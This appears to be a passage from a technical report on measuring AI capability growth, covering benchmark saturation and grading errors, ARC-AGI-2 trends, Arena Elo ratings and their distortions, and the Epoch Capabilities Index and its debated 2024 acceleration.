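*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives a lopsided S-curve from Schaeffer's formula for getting every token right. If this curve is correct, steady growth in the logarithm of training computation raises log-odds about three times as fast at a score of 5% as at 95%. A doubling in the pace of progress between those scores would then look like a slowdown.

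They also discuss counting nines of reliability, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. This is the same error-rate scale, but each step is a tenfold cut instead of a halving. They estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training computation. They argue that the choice between a percentage and a count of nines depends on what people need. An engineer who checks an AI system's code every few hours gains less and less as its success rate nears 100%, but one who wants it to work unattended for as long as possible keeps gaining.

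### Wrong answers, uneven tasks and small numbers

All these formulas assume that a perfect model would score 100%. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public sources, they reviewed 152 cases originally graded as failures and blamed the model for only four. The others came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or poor grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6*P*/18.

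After the experts corrected the grading and removed flawed questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. That is an increase of 1.4 in log-odds with no change in the model. On CritPt, a test of advanced physics, its score rose from 32.3% on 70 problems to 87.5% on the 54 that the experts kept. Most of that difference came from the grading, since the model scored 82.6% under the team's own procedure before anyone repaired a question.

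Errors in a benchmark's answer key can hide acceleration even when scores are converted to log-odds. Suppose a tenth of the key's answers are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 90%. In the S-curve example, the measured gain in log-odds in the fifth year then shrinks from 1 to 0.69. If capability improves twice as fast in the sixth year, the measured gain is still 0.69.

Making a benchmark harder by keeping the items that current models fail can add to the problem, because this also collects items with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this in image benchmarks. On one of them, ImageNet-Hard, accepting the corrected labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. For tests of choosing a word's intended meaning, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that once the leading systems are within a point of each other, the few percent of wrong labels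 start to decide their order. Even the ranking, which doesn't depend on how scores are scaled, is then unreliable.

Uneven difficulty also bends the curve when tasks come in clumps. If half the tasks are three units easier than the average and half are three units harder, steady progress from a score of 50% brings yearly log-odds gains of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.56. The pace seems to almost triple as models cross the gap and start solving the hard tasks. A test whose tasks are all about equally hard has high discrimination, meaning that its score rises sharply with capability, but this doesn't change a slope ratio in log-odds because it multiplies both rates equally.

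Finally, too few failures may remain to measure progress. On a test with 100 tasks, solving one more adds 0.04 to the log-odds at a score of 50% but 0.42 at 97%, and a perfect score has infinite log-odds. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models score near its practical ceiling and the differences between them are within statistical noise.

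One study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks, and less in larger tests. The exact count is uncertain because it depends on how much the size of a test affects the noise estimate. Changing that left only about a fifth of the benchmarks in the same category, although their order changed little.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 8.6% to 90.4%

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In results that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published in mid-2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4 with 8.6%, and Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick tied at zero. There's An AI For That, a listing site, gives 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4%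 for that model on 24 July. Counting mid-2025 as 1 July gives these speeds:

| Period | Score (%) | Points per month | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to 11 December 2025 | 8.6 to 54.2 | 8.5 | 0.47 |
| 11 December 2025 to 5 March 2026 | 54.2 to 83.3 | 10.5 | 0.52 |
| 5 March to 24 July 2026 | 83.3 to 90.4 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

After March, the pace fell to about a seventh of its earlier level in points but only to about a quarter in log-odds, so the ceiling explains part of the slowdown. ARC Prize called the July score competitive with previous leaders, which suggests that other models had come close to it earlier and that the last row somewhat understates the pace. The rest of the slowdown could be real, or the practical ceiling could be below 100%. If the highest attainable score were 92%, for instance, the last log-odds rate would be 0.38 a month, nearly three times as high.

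A couple of releases made the four weeks before 5 March look like a burst of progress. The pace was 1.9 times that of the previous eight weeks in points and 2.5 times in log-odds, so a rule triggered by a doubling of the pace would have fired on the log-odds scale but just missed on the points scale.

Scores also depend on the model's reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% at its high setting and 90.4% at its maximum, a difference of 0.22 in log-odds, or about a third of the whole gain since March. The same model scored 97.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1, which left almost nothing to gain, and 30.2% on the newer ARC-AGI-3, which is still below the steepest part of the curve.

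### Timing the climb

An evaluator could record only how long each benchmark lasts, from its release until models saturate it, and ignore the shape of the curve. Models took about 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2. If benchmarks used to last five years and now last one, that looks like acceleration on any scale.

But how long a benchmark lasts also depends on how its makers built it. On the S-curve, climbing from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 units of capability. If the tasks are similar enough in difficulty to make the curve twice as steep, the same climb takes 2.9 units, so the benchmark lasts half as long at the same rate of progress. It also lasts half as long if models already score 50% at release rather than 5%. And if errors in the answer key cap scores at 87%, no model can reach a 90% threshold.

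Averaging time to saturation over only the saturated benchmarks makes AI progress appear to accelerate even if its pace is constant. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old. Those benchmarks all saturated in under two years, while benchmarks of the same age that will take longer are still unsaturated and so are left out of the average. The average is therefore shorter for recent benchmarks than for old ones.

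## Elo-style ratings from head-to-head comparisons

A benchmark becomes less useful as models improve because its questions stay the same, whereas in head-to-head contests the opponents improve too. The United States Chess Federation has calculated ratings from head-to-head games since 1960, and Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, has done the same for chatbots since 2023. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

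### From wins to a rating

The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each player a positive strength π and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

The odds of A beating B are therefore π_A/π_B. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is the logarithm of this strength, stretched and shifted to give convenient numbers:

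*R* = 400 · log₁₀ π + constant

Putting the two together gives

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. A 200-point lead means a 76% chance, and a 100-point lead means 64%. The chance of winning rises with the lead along the same S-curve as in the benchmark examples, with an opponent in place of the test, and the same mathematics can rate models against test questions.

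Chess federations update players' ratings as results come in, by adding a fixed multiple of each player's actual score minus their expected score. For a top player the multiple is 10, so a favourite with a 100-point lead gains 3.6 points by winning and drops 6.4 by losing. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), a running score like this never settles on the true value, even when there is one. A batch calculation, which finds the strengths that best explain all the results at once, does settle. Arena first used running Elo scores and now fits a Bradley-Terry model, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

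The batch method suits AI better than it suits chess, because a model whose weights don't change is equally strong in all its games. Chess players can improve, and a running rating lags behind those who improve fast. In 1995 the US Chess Federation acknowledged that some schoolchildren were improving faster than its system could track. A similar lag in an AI metric would hide the start of an acceleration.

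### A hundred points a year

Suppose that the best chess engine starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points every year.

| Year | Lead in Elo | Odds of winning | Gain in odds | Chance of winning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 | 0.78 | 64 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 | 1.38 | 76 |
| 3 | 300 | 5.62 | 2.46 | 85 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 4.38 | 91 |

Elo rises by a constant 100 points a year, while the odds multiply by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, each year. The linear and exponential descriptions of chess progress that Ord compares can therefore both fit the same record. A twofold rule based on gains in odds would fire on this steady progress by year 3, as would one based on tasks per failure. A twofold rule based on Elo points would not fire until the engine gained 200 points in a year, which would more than triple the odds annually.

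The constant in the formula is arbitrary, so percentage growth in an Elo rating is as meaningless as percentage growth in a Celsius temperature. A rise from 1,200 to 1,300 is 8.3% growth, but if the operator had first added 1,000 to every rating, the same 100-point gain would be only 4.5%. Steady point gains also produce smaller percentages as ratings rise, which looks like a slowdown.

Differences in Elo do have a meaning if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. Under that assumption, a 100-point gain multiplies a player's odds by 1.78 against every opponent, but real players' results don't always fit this pattern. By 2023, weaker chess players were scoring better against stronger ones than their ratings predicted. In March 2024 the world chess federation, FIDE, responded by raising every rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000. This shrank the gap between a player rated 1,000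 and one rated 1,500 from 500 points to 300. Anyone calculating growth rates across that date would have to undo the change first.

### Points that change size

Results between players determine only the differences between their ratings, so the operator has to choose a reference point. Suppose the operator holds the average rating of the current field constant, and the field improves by 50 points a year while the best model improves by 100. The best model's published rating rises by only 50 points a year. If its true pace increases to 150 and the field's stays the same, its published gain doubles to 100, even though its true pace rose only 1.5-fold.

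On 18 November 2026, Arena dealt with a version of this problem in its agent indexes, which measure how models behave in real working sessions. It tied the scores to a set of established models, so a score no longer drops merely because the field's average changes. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, does not cover the text ranking based on votes.

A fixed reference point does not make ratings comparable over time if the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues found that non-English prompts grew from 23.9% of Arena's traffic in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Meanwhile, Arena had reduced 205 of its 243 public models, including most of the older ones, to almost no battles, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the results it earned on the old mix of prompts, so the gap between it and a new model reflects both progress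 and the change in prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated this problem with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Halfway through 2,000 battles, the mix of tasks shifted towards the second kind. Retiring one model at that point produced a completely different final ranking from leaving all four in. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it doesn't measure how large the problem was on the real site. In July 2025 Arena began weighting battles to correct for how often each model appears, but these weights can't supply the missing results of old models on new prompts.

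In chess, draws put a ceiling on the Elo scale, because they count as half a win and almost every game near perfect play is a draw. Suppose an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest. The perfect player scores 55%, a lead of just 35 Elo points, and no later engine can score higher against the first one. Engine testers get around this by starting games from positions that favor one side, which produce more wins and losses. These positions also widen the rating gaps between the same engines, so a point on the new list represents a smaller difference in strength than a point on the old one.

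Rating gaps based on Arena's votes can stretch in the same way. Suppose one model wins 45 votes against another, loses 25 and ties 30. Its lead is 70 points if ties count as half a win, and 102 points if they are dropped. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it randomly converts into battles. These votes are all decisive, and they come with longer and harder prompts and more coding. Arena corrected for biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat, but neither correction reverses the change in the mix of prompts.

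### When voters can't tell

The most serious problem for a rating of strong models may be that voters can't tell which of two good answers is better. Some of their votes are then effectively random, which pulls every result towards 50%. Suppose a tenth of votes are random and the best model improves by a true 100 points a year. Last year's model then appears to trail it by 90 points. If answers later become so good that half the votes are random, the same improvement is measured as 49 points. If the true pace doubles to 200 points a year at the same time, the measured gain is 92 points, up from 90, so the rating shows almost no acceleration.

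Random votes distort comparisons even more when the models are far apart in strength. If a tenth of votes are random, no model can be expected to win more than 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 511 points. If progress were constant and an evaluator compared each new model only with one from the starting year, the measured gains would still shrink, from 90, 86 and 81 points in the first three years to about 20 in the eighth.

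Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. That November it introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts, which Arena says separates models more sharply. Both changes are sensible for ranking models. But if two models are further apart on expert prompts than on ordinary ones, an Elo point represents a different amount of progress on each list, and an evaluator who switched to the expert list midway would record a false speed-up.

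### The best of 27

Companies can also choose which results enter the record. Arena let them test variants anonymously and publish only the score of the model they released. The highest of several noisy scores overstates a model's strength on average, even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

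The size of this inflation is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of the simulations, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its detailed account. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

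The disagreement is mostly about that spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above and the best of 50 is 2.25 above. The three estimates therefore imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. Voting noise alone gives a standard deviation of about 6 points after 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles, so Arena's figure is reasonable for variants of equal strength. Larger gains require variants that differ in how much voters like them, and Arena regards choosing the best of those as a legitimate use of the site.

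The researchers also ran a small live test. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. As Arena objected, the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise, not evidence of a flaw in the method. But 17 points is about two months of progress at 100 points a year, so noise of this size could distort a rate measured over a short window. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

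Selection distorts a growth rate when the amount of selection changes. A company that always tests 20 variants gets a similar bonus on every score, and the bonus cancels when one score is subtracted from the next. If a company goes from testing one variant to testing many, the whole bonus is added to a single year's growth. With a baseline of 100 points a year, a bonus of 100 points would look like a doubling of the pace, while a bonus of 11 would hardly matter.

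Training for the contest could have a larger effect than selecting the best performers. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to a gain of 204 Elo points, while the score on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, rather than the live site. That makes 204 a weaker estimate for Arena itself, but the result still shows that a model can get much better at a contest without improving on a broader test. In a related case, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

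Arena has since changed some of its rules. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they don't remove an advantage gained by appealing to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test multiple variants and withdraw them.

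### Where a rating could support a trigger

A rating makes most sense in a trigger when winning the contest is the ability people worry about. For example, if one AI system attacks a computer network that another defends, the odds of a successful attack matter directly. An Arena vote measures how well an answer pleases the person who asked, which is a poor guide to whether a model can automate AI research, the concern behind the companies' rate thresholds. The votes also become less informative as models become more capable than the people judging them.

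Keeping old models in the pool permanently could help with the other problem, the drifting scale. Models with public weights suit this best, because anyone can keep a copy, whereas a company can withdraw access to a closed model. But Singh and colleagues found that Arena had retired 87.8% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

A single old model would not work as a comparison point for long. If newer models gained 100 points a year, after eight years the old model would win only about one game in 101 against the newest, and a few careless votes would determine the measured gap. If the old model never won, the Bradley-Terry calculation would have no finite answer unless other models linked the two through wins in both directions. An evaluator therefore needs a series of preserved models, each close enough to the next to beat it fairly often, and has to keep testing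 all of them on the same mix of prompts with the same treatment of ties.

The ladder can also be used to test whether a point means the same thing at every distance. If it does, the gaps between neighbouring models should add up to about the gap found by comparing the oldest and newest directly. In the earlier example with a tenth of votes random, eight yearly steps would add up to 716 points, but the direct comparison would give 481. An evaluator who found a discrepancy that large would have to correct the flaw in the contest before trusting a slope ratio from it.

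## Capability indices that combine many benchmarks

When models saturate one benchmark, evaluators can add a harder one and use the scores of models tested on both to put the two benchmarks on a common scale. A ladder of preserved models works similarly, letting evaluators keep rating new models after the oldest opponents become too weak to be useful. The best-known index that links benchmarks this way is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of them. Anthropic has its own version.

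### A table with most of its cells empty

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five cells were empty. Cells are empty because few people test new models on questions that models mastered years ago, or old models on research-level mathematics, where they would score zero. Averaging each row wouldn't work, because a model tested only on hard benchmarks would look weak.

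Epoch instead assumes that three numbers explain each score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation

*score* = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

As in the earlier S-curve, *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The new parameter is α, the benchmark's discrimination, which sets how steeply the score rises as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the link function, here the standard logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, whatever α is.

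A test whose questions are all about equally hard has high discrimination for models near that level, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, but it barely distinguishes between models far above or below it. A test with questions of widely varying difficulty covers a longer range, but its results are noisier because only a few questions help to place any one model.

Epoch doesn't know any of these numbers in advance, so it estimates them together by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the filled cells. This is possible because some models have taken more than one test. If the same ten models all do better on a school maths test than on an olympiad test, the olympiad test is harder, and the scores show roughly how much harder. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the olympiad test with one that took only the school test.

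The original paper chose the values with the smallest squared errors. The current index uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that scores rise in a straight line over time.

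The fit does not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale fixes the freezing and boiling points of water. Choosing another pair of values would shift and stretch the scale without changing the ratio between any two slopes. It would change percentage growth, however, so percentage growth in ECI is meaningless, as it is in Elo.

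The two anchors have no margin of error because all other scores are measured from them, but the margins get wide for scores far from the anchors. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The width of that interval equals more than a year of progress at the pace of that time. This uncertainty matters for a trigger because old models supply the baseline.

### Two scores, one model

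The index uses each benchmark's difficulty and slope to turn scores into a position on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the older version of the grid puzzles discussed earlier, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model therefore needs about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Suppose a new model scores 65% on both. Solving the equation for capability gives

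*C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/α

where *p* is the score. At 65% the logarithm is 0.62. WeirdML therefore puts the model at 145.4 + 0.62/0.08, or 153.1, and ARC-AGI puts it at 145.4 + 0.62/0.21, or 148.3.

No single capability value predicts 65% on both tests, so the fitted value is a compromise. If the tests are equally noisy, the squared error is smallest at an ECI of about 149.1, where the equation predicts 57% on WeirdML and 68% on ARC-AGI. This is much closer to the estimate from ARC-AGI alone than to the one from WeirdML alone, because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability and so measure it more precisely. An error of five percentage points in the score moves the ARC-AGI estimate by one ECI point and the WeirdML estimate by almost three.

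The real index would leave this model out until it had more scores, but it weights tests in a similar way. Tests that are steep near the frontier largely determine where the frontier is.

### Fourteen points a year

An index built this way has no ceiling, because benchmark makers can keep adding harder tests. It also requires little new testing, since most of the scores already exist. Its recent scores have followed a nearly straight line, as a baseline should. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. With that baseline, a rule that triggers a pause when the rate doubles would take effect at 28 points a year.

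Epoch's trend line, extended to early November, reached about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. On 11 November, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within days, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The highest score is therefore at the top of the old trend's prediction interval and about five months ahead of the trend line.

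Whether this amounts to a doubling depends on the starting model. The best score rose at about 27 points a year, or 1.9 times the trend, from Claude Fable 5 (162.5, in June) to Fable 5.2. Measured from GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7, in April), it rose at 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the trend. Each figure depends on just two models and mixes scores from two versions of the index, so neither is reliable enough to judge whether progress has met a twofold threshold.

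Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an unchanged model can score differently from one version to the next. Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in a data set that Epoch compiled for models up to December 2025 and 122.6 in the one from September 2026. Part of that shift may come from the earlier data set's looser entry rules. Frontier models moved less (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1), but a rule based on the index would still have to recalculate the baseline and the current rate from the same version.

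The fit is also least certain for new benchmarks, which matter most for scoring frontier models. When hardly any model does well on a test, all the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method then probably overestimates the test's difficulty. The first model to do well on such a test may get too high an index score until other models have taken it.

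A combined index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capabilities. The paper found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Someone worried about automated AI research might care more about the coding result. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they are based on fewer tests, and anyone using one of them for a trigger would need good reason to think that the other skills involved in AI research improve along with it.

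### The break in April 2024

The ECI hasn't always risen at 14 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for an acceleration by fitting a line with a single bend to the frontier models (those that set a new record on release). The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with progress of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, on the paper's original scale. The ratio, 1.95, is just under the factor of two that the paper had chosen as its threshold. On simulated data without any acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time. Adding sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to the middle of 2024.

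Epoch AI repeated the exercise on the ECI itself, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, only 17 of which had set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend in the trend, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The fitted growth rate was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after, a ratio of 1.85.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two on measures that penalise the extra flexibility. The Bayes factor was 5.7 in favour of the bent line, which is moderate evidence. Epoch then resampled the 17 record-setters 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better in 80 to 90% of the samples, depending on the measure. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.1, and the 90% interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024.

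By September 2026, Epoch had enough reasoning models to fit a separate trend line to them. It compared record-setting reasoning models with earlier record-setting non-reasoning models, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

| Test | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone*, models since 2023 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Extended ECI, 2021–2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
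| Non-reasoning against reasoning models, 2023–2026 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

Only the last of these would have triggered a twofold rule, although all three describe nearly the same event on nearly the same index.

One reason for the difference is that two separate lines can have a gap between them. When the first reasoning models came out, their line started 4.7 points above the other one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. A single bent line can't include a jump, so the jump shows up as a steeper slope. Extended backwards, the reasoning line meets the other in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fit that requires the lines to join will therefore tend to date the bend too early, which may be why Epoch's April break comes before the models that supposedly caused it.

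The difference between a jump and a steeper slope would matter to anyone running a trigger, because a jump adds several months' progress only once, while a steeper slope adds extra progress every year. If AI itself is the cause, the slope may get steeper still.

### Three metrics out of four

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, asked whether the speed-up also appears on other measures. It tested four series:

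- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time;
- an index that Epoch built from individual questions on several maths benchmarks;
- a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can always fit old data closely, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early models, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. The conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, one of which interpolates between record-setters so that a burst of releases isn't mistaken for faster progress.

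On the first three metrics, accelerating curves fit better than a straight line. The best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, which began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. This result is awkward for a trigger because two straight lines would mean that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while a hyperbola would mean that it is still speeding up.

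The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't concentrated on. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could easily go unnoticed, and WeirdML isn't strong evidence either way.

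Epoch warns that the three positive results come mostly from programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately worked on and where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects ideal for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

### When the tests change with the models

Epoch claims in its guide to the index that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a change in slope means faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis rejects both claims. He thinks the 2024 acceleration may be at least partly an artefact of the tests.

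His argument starts with the link function, the assumed curve that alone determines how benchmark scores convert into distances in capability. On the logistic curve, going from 50% to 73% is as big a step as going from 73% to 88%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, on which the second step is only about two thirds as big as the first. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so the data hardly favour either.

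Lewis considers the choice between such curves a fairly minor problem because the trend keeps its broad shape. Even when he replaces each model's ECI with its rank, the ranks correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. That is reassuring about the order of the models but much less so about acceleration, because a straight line and a line whose slope doubles halfway along correlate at almost 0.99. A distortion could therefore leave the correlation very high and still create or remove a doubling of the slope.

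He is more worried by the assumption that the curve relating scores to general capability has the same shape for every benchmark, differing only in position and steepness. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. But without this assumption, the fit can't distinguish faster progress from benchmarks with steeper curves.

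For example, suppose models gain 2.1 in log-odds each year on the tests that matter at the frontier. That is a gain of 10 ECI points if those tests have a slope of 0.21, but 15 points if the slope is 0.14. Epoch has to estimate the slope from models that also took older tests, and those models often score close to the ceiling on the older tests, where the exact shape of the curve matters most.

An error at such a joint affects everything above it. For example, if an old test has a slope of 0.1 and enough wrong answers in its key to cap scores at 95%, two models near the top that are really 10 index points apart would score about 76% and 87%. A fit that didn't allow for the cap would put them 7.5 points apart, overestimate the slope of the next test by a third, and understate all later progress on that test by a quarter. This would hide an acceleration. The fit would show a false acceleration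 if old tests spread models out more near the top than the logistic curve allows.

Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the average discrimination (slope) of older ones, or about twice when he removes a penalty that pulls the estimated slopes towards each other. Steeper slopes alone don't bias the index, because the fit divides by the slope. But he is suspicious because the new benchmarks mostly test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, and arrived at about the same time as the reasoning models. If they measure what those models are especially good at, they would separate the new models particularly sharply, and the index would start to measure more of that skill and less of everything else.

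Suppose, as a simplified example, that models have always gained 15 points a year in reasoning and 5 in everything else. If reasoning makes up 20% of the tests, the combined score rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks bring its share to 80%, the score rises by 13 points a year. The second slope is 1.86 times the first, almost exactly the ratio Epoch found, although neither rate of improvement has changed.

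Unlike this simple average, the real index also scores old models on the new tests where results exist, which should limit the effect. But old models tend to score close to zero on new tests, and such scores carry little information about how far apart the models are.

Lewis reads the other metrics in the same way. WeirdML, which didn't accelerate, is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so no change of tests could create a bend. Of the maths benchmarks, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and it has 30–40% less discrimination than the later ones. METR's time horizon also combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks. If a long task is a chain of short ones, a small improvement in each step greatly improves performance on the whole task, so the longer tasks should discriminate more sharply. Lewis finds that the METR trend bends upwards at about the point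 where progress shifts from the short actions to the longer tasks.

He calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the link between a test's age and its slope certainly has large exceptions. ARC-AGI dates from 2019 and has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML came out in January 2025 and has a slope of 0.08. Two benchmarks are too few to overturn the average, however.

Public reactions to new models give the artefact theory a little more support. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step is about 1.6 times as large on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The paper suggests that the many releases in between made GPT-5 seem less impressive, and that its estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, and public impressions don't form an interval scale either.

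### Would the speed-up survive?

Epoch has run several checks, but most of them don't test whether the mixture of benchmarks causes the bend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* refitted the model 100 times with random selections of benchmarks and got a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64, compared with 0.55 when using all of them. So the average rate doesn't depend on a few unusual benchmarks. But each random selection contains roughly the same mixture as the full set, with older benchmarks testing language and common sense and newer ones testing reasoning. If the mixture causes the bend, it will appear in all the selections too.

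Another check compared benchmarks on which leading companies had published their results with benchmarks on which they hadn't, to see whether companies were training for the tests they advertise. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. This is evidence against crude gaming, but it doesn't rule out that benchmark makers and AI companies both shifted their focus towards reasoning at the same time.

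Agreement between metrics is a better reply, but the metrics overlap considerably. The ECI also includes MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock olympiad-qualifying problems from Epoch's maths index. METR's tasks are separate, but they are mostly about software, and METR's statistical method uses the same kind of logistic curve. Estimates of how much the time horizon accelerated also differ. Epoch's analysis of data up to December 2025 gives 40%, with the break in October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a 75% speed-up. Together, the three metrics make a good case that AI progress in maths and programming sped up, but they are much weaker evidence that everything else did too.

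A commenter on Lewis's post noted that he called the choice of link function minor, yet his main objection seemed to depend on it. Lewis replied that swapping one curve for another on every benchmark changes little, but allowing each benchmark its own curve removes the common scale. He compared the benchmarks to rulers laid end to end, which can have uneven marks without much harm but must be the same length.

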